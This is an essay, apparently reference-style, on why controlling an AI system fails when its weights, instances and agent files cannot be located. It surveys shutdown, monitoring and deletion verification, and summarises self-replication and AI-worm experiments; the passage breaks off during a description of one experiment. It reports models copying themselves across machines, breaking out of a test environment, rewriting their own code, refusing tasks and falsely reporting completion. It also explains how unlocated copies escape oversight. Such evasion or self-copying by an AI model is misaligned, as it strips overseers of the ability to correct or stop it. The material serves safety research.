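# Why control fails when an AI system's location and copies cannot be tracked

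## What there is to locate: weights, running instances and agent files

In AI safety, control of a system means being able to watch what it does, correct it and shut it down. Each of these acts takes place on particular machines. To stop a model, an engineer has to stop the computers that run it, and to withdraw a faulty version, the engineer has to find every file from which someone could start it again. This is rarely difficult with ordinary software, which mostly stays where its users installed it, though computer viruses and worms are exceptions. Present AI systems can write code, operate servers and use online services, so one could in principle copy itself to machines that its overseers do not know about.

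Developers, cloud companies and governments have five main kinds of measures against this: securing the stored model, logging what running models do, tracking the chips, identifying which model a copy came from, and detecting copies that run without permission. What each can achieve depends on what a deployed AI system consists of. It has three parts: a large file of numbers, the computers that run the file, and a much smaller set of text and software that turns the running model into an agent with a task and a memory. Each part can exist in many copies and can move without the others.

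### Weights

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on numbers set during training, called weights. A 2024 study of weight security by RAND, a US research organization, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has these files can run the model or train it further. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, warned that a thief could remove the model's safety training through further training.

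The size of the file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. Developers commonly use two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes 10¹² × 2 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 27 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes (GB), which is smaller than many video games.

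Real files are somewhat larger than these calculated sizes. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which would take up 1.4 TB. The download is 1.56 TB, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company. It is larger because the format adds a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers, and parts of the network stay at higher precision.

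To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, with room left over for the text in progress. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), because it picks 16 of its 896 sub-networks each time. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves almost no memory, since the next token may need a different 16. Eight GPUs with 192 GB each have a total of 1.536 TB, too little for the weights alone. A catalog from the computer maker Dell shows Moonshot AI's model card beside a server with NVIDIA's larger B300 chips, eight of which have about 2.3 TB.

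Smaller models need far less. Local AI Master, a website for people who run models on their own hardware, says Kimi K3's trillion-parameter predecessor, K2.6, is about 520 GB in four-bit form and needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips. 88plug's *Qwen3.6-27B-W4A16* is a compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a single gaming graphics card.

| What someone would copy | Size | Hardware to run it at useful speed |
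|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | Four servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each |
| Kimi K3, about four bits | 1.56 TB | One server with eight B300 GPUs |
| Kimi K2.6, four bits | 520 GB | One server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| Qwen3.6-27B, two bytes | 54 GB | One 80 GB data-center GPU |
| Qwen3.6-27B, four bits | 14 GB | One 24 GB consumer graphics card |
| Text files that define one OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | Any small server, plus access to a model |

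The hardware column lists the requirements for comfortable use. A machine below the listed minimum may still run the model, but much more slowly, because some software can keep part of the model in ordinary memory or on disk.

### Running instances

Weights stored on a disk produce no output until a program runs them, which is called inference. An instance is one running copy of a model, made up of a set of GPUs with the weights loaded and a program that feeds text through them. To make a second instance, someone loads the same file on a second set of GPUs. This does not change the original or leave any trace on it.

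Instances are hard to count because they do not correspond to the conversations or agents that a user sees. A commercial service runs many identical instances and spreads incoming requests over them. One instance works on requests from many users at once, and two successive messages in the same conversation may go to different hardware. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the user's partner in conversation is best understood as a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware instance. Whether or not he is right, such a thread has no fixed machine, so switching off the server that produced its last reply need not end it.

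An agent's location is also ambiguous, because an agent can involve several computers. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It receives a task, proposes an action such as a command to execute, sees the result and proposes the next action. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, splits the usual arrangement into three computers. An inference server holds the weights and generates text. A scaffold server keeps the agent's memory and runs the loop, repeatedly calling the inference server. An execution server runs the code that the agent writes. "The machine that the AI agent is running on" could mean any of the three. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent working on someone's laptop, where its commands run on the laptop while its weights stay in Anthropic's data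 center. The agent can do a lot of damage to the laptop, but it has no advantage over any other outside hacker in reaching its own weights.

Some set-ups use fewer than three computers. Small ones often run the loop and the commands on one machine, and some research gives an agent direct access to weights on the machine where its code runs. The agent is then much closer to having everything it would need to copy itself.

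### Agent files

Agent files are the instructions, memory and software around a model that make it act as a particular agent. In the three-computer arrangement, they are mostly on the scaffold server. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a commercial version, in which the program that calls the model runs separately from the sandbox where code executes. A session log records every model call, tool call and result, and Anthropic's engineers can rebuild a whole run from it at any point. This design protects customers from crashes. Because the agent's history is an ordinary record, another machine with access to the same model could also use it to continue where the first one stopped.

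Agent files are tiny. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, stores what distinguishes one agent from another in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes (KB). Everything else is software that anyone can download. A 2 TB weight file is 40 million times as large.

The agent's fifty kilobytes of text are easy to copy, but the copy needs a model to run. It can rent one over the internet from a provider or use an instance running locally. Changing the model also changes the agent, which keeps its instructions and memories but gets its abilities from the new weights. The agent's files and the weights are separate, so deleting one leaves the other intact.

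### Open weights, closed weights and unwanted copies

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and customers send text to servers run by the developer or a partner and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 or Qwen3.6-27B. NVIDIA (2026) republished Qwen3.6-27B in compressed form under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, noted in 2024 that a company can customize an open model and keep the result closed, so the distinction applies to particular files more than to whole families of models.

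Self-exfiltration occurs when a model causes its own weights to leave its developer's systems without permission. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses a wider definition, which also covers theft by outsiders and access to the weights in their secure storage, even if they are not transferred. Companies that sign the Code commit to reporting such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

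Self-replication is when a model sets up a working copy of itself, or of a different model, on another machine. Researchers have tested it in controlled experiments. It only partly overlaps with self-exfiltration. A closed-weight model that moves its file to a storage service has exfiltrated itself but not replicated, because no copy is running there yet. An open-weight model can replicate without exfiltration by downloading its weights from a public website and running them on another machine.

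An unauthorized deployment is an instance that runs without the permission of whoever is responsible for the model or the machine. For open-weight models, permission to use the machine is often the deciding factor. Anyone may run Kimi K2.6, but running it on a hijacked university server is still unauthorized. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses a related term, "rogue deployment", for a deployment that lacks the developer's safety measures. The two usually coincide, but if a senior employee who is authorized to run the model skips the monitoring out of haste, the deployment is rogue but not unauthorized.

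The model, an employee or an outside attacker may start such a deployment, either inside the developer's own data center or somewhere else. Redwood Research suspects that deployments inside the data center are harder to prevent. A developer can cap or notice the traffic when a file of a terabyte or more leaves the building, but a copy that stays inside produces no such traffic. But the developer knows where the building is and can end an inside deployment by shutting down the whole data center, at great expense. Once a copy runs outside, there may be no known building to shut down.

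### The inventory

Acting on a copy therefore depends on having an inventory, a complete record of the places that hold a model's weights and the machines that run its instances. For closed-weight models, the developer is the natural keeper of this inventory. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to keeping a similar record, a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the parameters of an unreleased model. Tracking weights takes some effort even in-house. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected the practice to decline.

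The registry lists only storage, so it is an incomplete inventory. It doesn't show how many instances a listed server is running or whether they serve approved purposes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the commitment also lapses once a model's parameters are available for public download, and it never applies to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of some downloadable model. The second exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. Moonshot AI's own results put its open-weight Kimi K3 ahead of the closed-weight Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine coding tests it reports. A developer could argue that this makes the Claude model "inferior" overall, though that is debatable.

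Outsiders see even less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined American and European rules as of 2025 and found that they focus on systems offered to external users. Because their scope is ambiguous, the rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so a regulator may be unable to see those instances at all.

Outside the developer, each party knows only part of where a model is. A cloud provider knows which customer rents which machine, but usually not which model the customer runs on it. A model host such as Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing weights, can count downloads and take a file down, but cannot track a file after it is downloaded. The owner of a device can find out what runs on it, but has to think to check. No one combines this information, and for an open-weight model no one could, because people pass copies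 on without telling the host.

### Four cases

Four situations cover most of the range, from a model whose keeper could have a full inventory to one for which none can exist.

| Case | Who could list the stored weights | Who could list the running instances |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frontier model inside its developer's data center | The developer | The developer, with the data center's owner if the space is rented |
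| B. Frontier model copied to outside data-center hardware | Nobody, beyond the developer's own copies | Cloud providers know the machines and customers, seldom the model |
| C. Open-weight model on rented or compromised GPUs | Nobody; the model host can count downloads | Cloud providers, as in case B; the owner of a compromised machine, on discovering the intrusion |
| D. Small model on consumer devices | Nobody | Each owner, for one device |

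A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In case A, suppose a closed-weight frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is doing research as an agent on its developer's cluster and starts a second instance there without approval. The weights have not moved, and every machine involved belongs to an organization that wants to find the instance and has the authority to shut it down.

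In case B, a copy of the same model has reached servers that an unknown customer rents from a cloud company in another country. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs four servers, each with eight 80 GB GPUs. Quantized to four bits, it fits on one. Whoever controls the copy therefore has a strong reason to compress it, which also makes it less conspicuous.

Case C needs no theft of weights. It includes Kimi K2.6 running on a rented server or on GPUs that an intruder has taken over. Renting a server for the model is routine. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, recommends it for its A100 and H100 machines, which start at $1.09 an hour. The servers are similar to those in case B, but thousands of legitimate customers run the same file, so finding it on a machine is not evidence that anything is wrong.

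An example of case D is the four-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B running on a gaming computer with an RTX 4090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A model of this size is much weaker than those in the other cases, but it can run at home on a machine that no cloud company administers. There are far more such machines than servers that could hold Kimi K3.

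## Which forms of oversight depend on knowing where a model is

The argument that control depends on location has three premises. Overseers act on a model by acting on something with an address, such as a computer, a file or an account. They can act only on those they can locate and have the power to change. And copies of a model are interchangeable, so a copy that overseers miss works as well as before and can be used to make more. So oversight that has to reach every copy needs a complete inventory of where the copies are.

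The premise that copies are interchangeable is true of any digital file. The other premises are less certain, because some kinds of oversight are useful even with partial knowledge, and a few don't require knowing where the weights are. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The table divides oversight more finely, into six acts.

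| Act | What the overseer has to know | What fails otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | Every machine running an instance and every stored copy of the weights | Missed instances keep running, and missed files allow a restart |
| Monitoring | Every running instance, and where to record its inputs and outputs | The overseer sees only some of the instances, perhaps the best-behaved ones |
| Retraining or patching | Every stored copy of the weights | Old versions stay in use beside the corrected one |
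| Cutting off access and money | The accounts, keys and suppliers that each copy uses, but often not where its weights are | Copies with other accounts, or with no bills to pay, carry on |
| Attributing an action | Which instance acted, on which machine, and who is responsible for it | The overseer may act against the wrong party |
| Verifying that an order was obeyed | Every place where a copy could be | Nobody can tell a true report of deletion from a false one |

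### The six acts in practice

To shut down a model completely, an operator needs to know where all its running instances and stored files are. Legislators have tended to require shutdown only for copies the developer controls. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping training, and stopping the operation of the model and its derivatives where these were "controlled by a developer". A developer could therefore have met this duty while a stolen copy kept running on someone else's server. The bill dealt with the escape of weights separately, as a type of safety incident.

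Overseers who do not know which machines an AI system is running on can still shut down every machine in an area, or cut the networks and power those machines need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls this containment, as distinct from neutralization, which removes the threat itself. Containment requires only the locations of data centers, networks and power stations, which are public or easy to learn. But it does a lot of damage to everyone else, and if overseers lift it before neutralizing the system, the threat could return from dormant copies on scattered devices. Similarly, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) concludes that a worldwide internet shutdown might slow or contain a widely distributed system but would not eradicate it.

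Monitoring loses effectiveness more gradually when some instances cannot be located. Instances with the same weights have much in common, so an overseer can learn something about the others by watching some of them. This inference is weakest for unauthorized instances, where it matters most, because they are more likely than ordinary ones to have been retrained or given different agent files, and so may behave differently. Outsiders can also notice the effects of an instance without knowing where it runs, but they depend on the operators of the affected networks to tell them.

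A patch for a model is a new weight file or new software around the old one. Ordinary programs can update automatically because each installation contacts its maker. A copied weight file doesn't do this, so someone has to install the patch on each machine. Even then, whoever holds an open-weight model can often undo the patch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

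Cutting off access and money is the clearest exception to the argument. If an agent's files are on an unknown server but it rents its model from a commercial provider, the provider can stop the agent without finding the server by cancelling its account, at least until it gets another one. The method also works on a copy that runs its own weights on rented GPUs, if investigators can trace the payments. It does not work on a model running on hijacked machines (one form of case C) or on a home computer whose owner pays the electricity bill (case D).

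*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which a total of 50 officials, former officials and analysts advised a fictional US president after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Attribution became the central problem, because participants did not know at first who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they considered these responses mutually exclusive. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide. They wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down the compromised systems, and said that the United States had none. Because the scenario was invented, the exercises are evidence about what officials would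 need to know, not about how likely such an attack is.

Attribution also includes ruling a model out. A developer can truthfully say "none of our instances did this" only if it has records of all of them. If a copy has leaked, even perfect records of the developer's own instances can't rule out the model, because the leaked copy could be responsible.

### Proving that a copy is gone

Verifying obedience is the most demanding act, because inspecting one machine does not show what is on another. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, illustrate the general problem with a locked safe. The owner can see whether a safe came back unopened, but someone who returns or deletes a digital file may have kept an equally good duplicate. *Proving Erasure* (2019) likewise explains that a server cannot prove that it has no secret backup, because copying ordinary data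 is undetectable. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) still starts from this impossibility.

The impossibility applies to ordinary, classical data. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, and Broadbent and Islam use this to make deletion provable. The sender encodes a message in quantum particles, some of which carry information needed to read the message while the others serve as checks. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in a way that gives the correct check values but destroys the information in the other particles. A recipient who sends back the correct values has almost certainly lost the message, even if they later learn the key.

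This scheme does not help with a model that is already running. It protects a message that the recipient cannot yet decrypt, whereas GPUs need the weights as ordinary bits, which anyone with sufficient access to the machine can copy. A regulator who orders a company to delete a model can check the company's known servers, examine its records and question its staff. These checks may show that deletion is very likely, but they do not prove it.

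### Leike's rule of thumb

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave a short version of the argument in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). Leike defines control of a model as the ability to stop it, limit who can use it, move it or delete it. A controlled model may still do harm before anyone notices, but you can then stop it and limit further harm. For the near future, Leike suggests the rule of thumb that you control a model if it is running on your servers.

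The rule is right about authority. In case A, where a frontier model starts an extra instance inside its developer's data center, nobody disputes the developer's right to end that instance. But the developer can own the servers without knowing which one is running it. Until the developer finds out, it can stop the instance only by shutting down far more than it wants to.

Ownership also doesn't ensure that anyone notices a problem in time. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, the model host. According to *Asking Nicely*, a commentary on the incident, there were thousands of attacks over roughly a week, and it was unclear how many came before OpenAI knew. If the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, as they normally do in a developer's own tests, Leike's rule would count the model as controlled the whole time. This is consistent with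 Leike's definition, which concerns the ability to stop a model, but that ability achieves little without monitoring.

The rule can also be too strict. Many developers run their models on rented machines, and a cooperative cloud provider can switch off a machine as quickly as a developer could switch off its own. Leike worries about other people's servers because their administrators may respond slowly or refuse. The developer therefore needs dependable control over the machine, which usually comes from owning it but doesn't have to.

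A larger difficulty is that "the model" in the rule can only mean one copy. A developer whose weights have leaked can still restrict, move or delete the original on its own servers, but to control the model as a whole, it would need to be able to do the same to every copy.

Leike also considers exfiltration "likely impossible to reverse", because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to find. This is certainly true of weights that a developer has published, which Leike describes as already exfiltrated. It is less obvious for case B, in which a frontier model reaches a cloud company abroad. If the developer notices the transfer within the hour, identifies the receiving server and persuades the provider to wipe it, the exfiltration has been undone, provided no one has copied the file again. The provider's traffic records might show that no file of that size left the server, but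 the developer would be relying on those records being complete and on nobody having removed a disk. Leike's claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what developers can know. Some exfiltrations may be reversed, but the developer can rarely be sure that any particular one has been.

### Why finding almost every copy is not enough

Suppose *n* copies exist and one round of searching finds and removes each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of removing all of them is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99, this is about 37% for 100 copies and 0.004% for 1,000.

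| Chance of finding each copy | All of 10 copies | All of 100 copies | All of 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If there are ten times as many copies, the overseers' miss rate must be about ten times lower to give them the same chance of removing every copy. To have a 95% chance of removing all 1,000 copies, they could miss only about one copy in 20,000.

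If a sweep removes each of *n* copies with probability *p*, it leaves *n*(1 − *p*) copies on average, or ten out of 1,000 when *p* is 0.99. If all the copies were running and equally active, this would end 99% of the activity, which is an excellent result for many purposes. But any of the remaining ten can be copied again, so the outcome depends on whether removal is faster than copying.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, and correlation between copies can help the overseers. Identical copies share a file and often a set-up, so whatever exposes one may expose the rest. In the extreme case, a method finds either every copy or none. The chance of finding them all is then *p*, or 99%, whether there are 100 copies or a million. The average number of survivors is the same as before, but there is now a 1% chance that every copy survives.

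A milder form of correlation arises when the overseers are unsure how good their method is. If the method is equally likely to find 99.9% or 98.1% of copies, it finds 99% on average. The chance of removing all 1,000 copies is then about 18%, compared with 0.004% for a method known to find 99%. Almost all of the 18% comes from the case where the method finds 99.9%.

Differences between the copies have the opposite effect. A method that always finds 990 of the 1,000 copies and never finds the other ten also averages 99%, but its chance of complete success is zero. This is the more worrying pattern if a system spreads copies to survive, because putting some where searches do not reach would help it do so. Copies that are stored but not running are even harder to find because they produce no output or traffic.

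A sweep that finds nothing does not show that no copies remain. Suppose the overseers think there is a 50% chance that one copy is left, and that their next sweep would find it nine times out of ten. If the sweep finds nothing, Bayes' rule reduces the chance that a copy remains to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. A second empty sweep would reduce it to about 1% if its misses were independent of the first's. But if the one-in-ten chance of a miss is the chance that the copy is somewhere the sweep cannot reach, such as a disconnected disk or a server in an uncooperative country, repeating the sweep leaves the chance at 9%, and the overseers need a different method. They also have to estimate the nine-in-ten figure, and the copies they have already found are a poor guide because those were probably the easiest to find.

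### Objections

One objection is that exact copies of a model share its values, so if the model is honest and accepts correction, an unlisted copy is no great danger. Leike partly agrees, noting that a model able to exfiltrate itself would not necessarily choose to, but concludes that the burden is on the developers of such a model to prove it is aligned. Anthropic tries to instill the right disposition in its Claude models. Its published guidance asks Claude not to attempt self-exfiltration, hide from legitimate monitoring or undermine the people entitled to retrain it or shut it down. If someone has stolen the weights, the guidance says Claude should not treat the thief as a legitimate overseer and should do its best to act as Anthropic's official decision-making processes would want.

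A model that reliably behaved this way would also make the inventory easier to keep, since its copies could report where they were and would stop when told to. But it is hard to know whether a model does. Anthropic accepts in its guidance that training may leave a model with flawed values without the model being aware of it, and that people cannot yet verify a model's values well enough to do without oversight. It argues that a model with good values loses little by accepting oversight, while oversight of a model with bad values may avert a disaster. Overseers get that benefit only for copies they can reach. Good behavior after an incident does not prove that a model has good values, because, as *Asking Nicely* points out, a model can seem more aligned without being so.

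Even well-founded trust in the original model would not extend to every descendant, because further training can remove the model's values while keeping its abilities. Unmodified copies share any flaw that the developer later discovers in the original. Alignment therefore reduces the risk that a model will copy itself without permission, but it protects much less against theft and undiscovered faults.

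Leike largely accepts the objection that a few copies without much money or hardware can do little, at least when it comes to competing with AI companies. An escaped model would struggle to get enough GPUs to improve itself, and would fall behind newer models. Leike expects it to find some way to pay its cloud bills, possibly through crime, which would do real harm but not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Scarce hardware also limits how many large instances can run at once. All this reduces the harm a missed copy can do, but it doesn't help anyone find the copy, and a stored file needs almost no resources to remain usable. Leike also points out that as security improves, the models that still escape will be more capable.

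Overseers need an inventory of a model's copies because they cannot ask for cooperation until they know whom to ask, but an inventory is not sufficient. They may know exactly where a copy is and still be unable to act against it, because the machine's owner refuses to help or a foreign government protects it. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with a system entrenched in several countries would take either coordination or violations of their sovereignty. Participants in the RAND exercises faced a similar problem with manufacturers, some of them abroad, whose help would be needed to shut down robots and other connected machines.

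Some defenses don't depend on knowing where a model is. The RAND participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, and one was to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. This protects likely targets even if nobody can find the model, but it doesn't give anyone control over the model.

The argument therefore holds in full for permanent shutdown, for correcting a fault in every copy and for verifying that either has happened. These acts need a complete inventory, so finding most of the copies is not enough. Monitoring, attribution and cutting off resources can partly succeed without one, since each copy or account that the overseers identify gives them something to act on. In case A, a developer with good records could perform all six acts. In case B, it would first have to find the outside copies and could rarely be sure it had found them all.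 No one can recall the weights of the open-weight models in cases C and D, so overseers can only find and stop particular instances.

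## What experiments show about models copying themselves

A few gaps in an inventory matter more if a model can make new copies than if only people can. Since 2025, several research groups have placed language models in isolated computer systems and asked them to set up working copies. Success rates have risen, but "the model copied itself" has meant different things in different studies. In some, the model copied its own weights. In others, it installed a smaller model while its own weights stayed on a company's servers. Only copying its own weights produces another instance of the same model, so only that counts as self-replication on a strict definition.

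### The 2025 tests

One of the first broad tests of self-copying, *RepliBench*, came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It divided the job into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting them running on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers without coming back under human control. No model had to copy itself from start to finish. The 20 evaluations, with 86 tasks in total, used simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

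The best of the seven models that AISI tested had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on 7% of tries meets it if the tries are independent. The standard is sensible when failures go unnoticed, but misleading if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

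The models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They could not pass the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments or to get weights past realistic defenses. AISI expected the identity-check results to improve as image generators got better. It cautioned that a model that fails a necessary step probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to combine them.

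In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. They required a system to create a running copy that had the same functions as the original and could keep running without it. They used open-weight models because every copy of an agent built on a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's o1, would still depend on the developer's servers.

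Researchers tested 32 AI systems ten times each, and 11 replicated themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. With only ten trials, one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the result is better evidence that a model this small can replicate than of how often it does.

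The conditions were easy, with the original and the copy in separate software containers on one physical server. The system had to get access to the target, move the files, install whatever was missing, and then find and run the programs that start the model and the agent. Those programs already existed, so the task was closer to a difficult software installation than to an escape.

In an earlier paper by the Fudan group, two models with about 70 billion parameters started copies of themselves on a separate file system in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that paper, also finds gaps in the statistics, but sees value in studying exfiltration with weak models under tight control. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any AI, but the language models could also deal with problems nobody had planned for.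 Pan and colleagues saw systems explore their surroundings, work out how they themselves were built, and revise their plans when a step failed. Some shut down other programs that were in the way.

Shortly before the Fudan study, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models could do only a few of the steps needed to copy themselves, although those models ranked well above the Fudan group's on public leaderboards. The software around the model may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues had their agents plan three steps ahead and list what was still missing before each action. Models can also score lower because they are reluctant to do the task. AISI saw models refuse a task after noticing that the environment was simulated, skip parts that seemed unethical, or report that they had finished without having done anything. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it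 appears.

### Breaking into the next machine

The Fudan systems copied themselves to a device the researchers had made available. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported on agents that first had to break into their target. Each target ran a web application with one of four kinds of security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw without help, gain access, and start a model there along with a copy of its own software and instructions.

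Qwen3.6-27B, the small model from case D, copied its own weights in 33% of attempts while running on a single data-center GPU. Qwen3.5-122B, an earlier and much larger model, succeeded in only 6% to 19%. An overseer trying to find copies of the newer model would therefore be looking for a smaller file, from a model that copies itself more reliably.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Both copied the weights of a Qwen model rather than their own, which stayed with their developers. The 81% therefore applies only to the first copy, because a successful Claude agent left behind a Qwen agent, which would make the next copy at Qwen's success rate. With one attempt per step and a 33% success rate for Qwen, a chain that starts with Claude would complete two steps 27% of the time and three steps 9% of the time. If Claude could copy itself,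 the chain would complete three steps 53% of the time.

The copies could repeat the process against new targets, and they did form chains, one of which crossed four countries in 2 hours 41 minutes. An investigator following such a chain would need help from machine owners, and perhaps courts, in each country, which usually takes far longer.

Live in the Future, a website that examined the study, notes that the conditions strongly favored the agents. A competent administrator would have fixed the flaws. The researchers told the agents to replicate and let them execute commands with no human review, and every target had a GPU able to run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company network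 with even moderate monitoring. By contrast, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

O'Reilly's point is convincing for any particular well-run company, but a system trying to spread could instead target badly defended machines that have a suitable GPU. Palisade's experiment cannot show how many of those exist or how hard they are to find, because the researchers supplied the machines.

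### A week in a simulated company

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when copying goes on for days. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they rely on stops them. The researchers, mostly from the University of Toronto, built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate approach for each machine. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU, without further training.

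Researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, meant to resemble a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most.

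The worm took over its target in 44% of attempts, and 88% of the machines it took over ran a copy, so roughly 39% of attempts produced a copy. If all machines were equally hard to take over and the attempts were independent, five attempts per machine would have reached 92% of the network. The copies had a week and kept returning to machines where others had failed, but they still missed more than a third. Those machines were probably much harder for this model, so adding more copies would have helped little. A better model might have reached them, since most failed break-ins were due to mistakes in this model's code rather than a bad choice of approach.

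Three other machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could read the published descriptions and took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An open-weight model's age is therefore a poor guide to which flaws it can use.

Most of the worm's copies consisted only of agent files. Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, and copies on the others could not run a model, so they sent their requests elsewhere. In the main runs, all requests went to a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, because the researchers did not have enough hardware to equip every simulated network. These runs therefore did not test whether the worm could support itself on captured hardware. The pool also probably made the worm spread faster than a real one that starts with one GPU, because the real worm's copies would have to wait for each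 other.

The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with their own GPUs. The worm installed the model, started it and launched a working agent in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. The measured rate was lower than the 88% for starting an agent without its own model, so setting up the model seems to be the harder part.

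This arrangement makes a list of the machines that hold weights a poor guide to where a system is active. In a network like the simulated one, the weights would be on at most five machines and the agents on about twenty. Overseers who found every machine with weights could stop all the agents at once, although the agents' files would remain. If they missed one, the agents could continue more slowly, because Guan and colleagues designed the worm to redirect its requests when a GPU machine becomes unavailable.

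The experiment also illustrated how difficult it is to keep such an inventory, even on a network of 33 machines that the researchers had built themselves. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had instructed it to. The researchers concluded that they could not trust its logs as proof of where it had spread, so they also examined each machine directly and counted a copy only when both records agreed.

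Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the worm under favorable conditions. They planted at least one flaw in every machine, and no machine had antivirus software, an active firewall or an intrusion detection system. The results therefore do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many strong ones, or last long once defenders were looking for it. The researchers also made the worm weaker than it could have been, because they deliberately left out features that would hide it and used a model well behind the best available in 2026. Nobody knows how far the easy targets and the weaker worm offset each other, so 62% is not a forecast for any actual network.

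### Household devices

All of these copies needed data-center hardware somewhere. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could copy itself without it, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Their post describes several experiments, and much of the disagreement about it comes from treating them as one.

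The first experiment tested whether cheap hardware can run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 GB of memory, far too little for a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they divided the model among all 15 over a local network. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many such answers to install one piece of software. People set up the boxes, so this experiment involved no replication.

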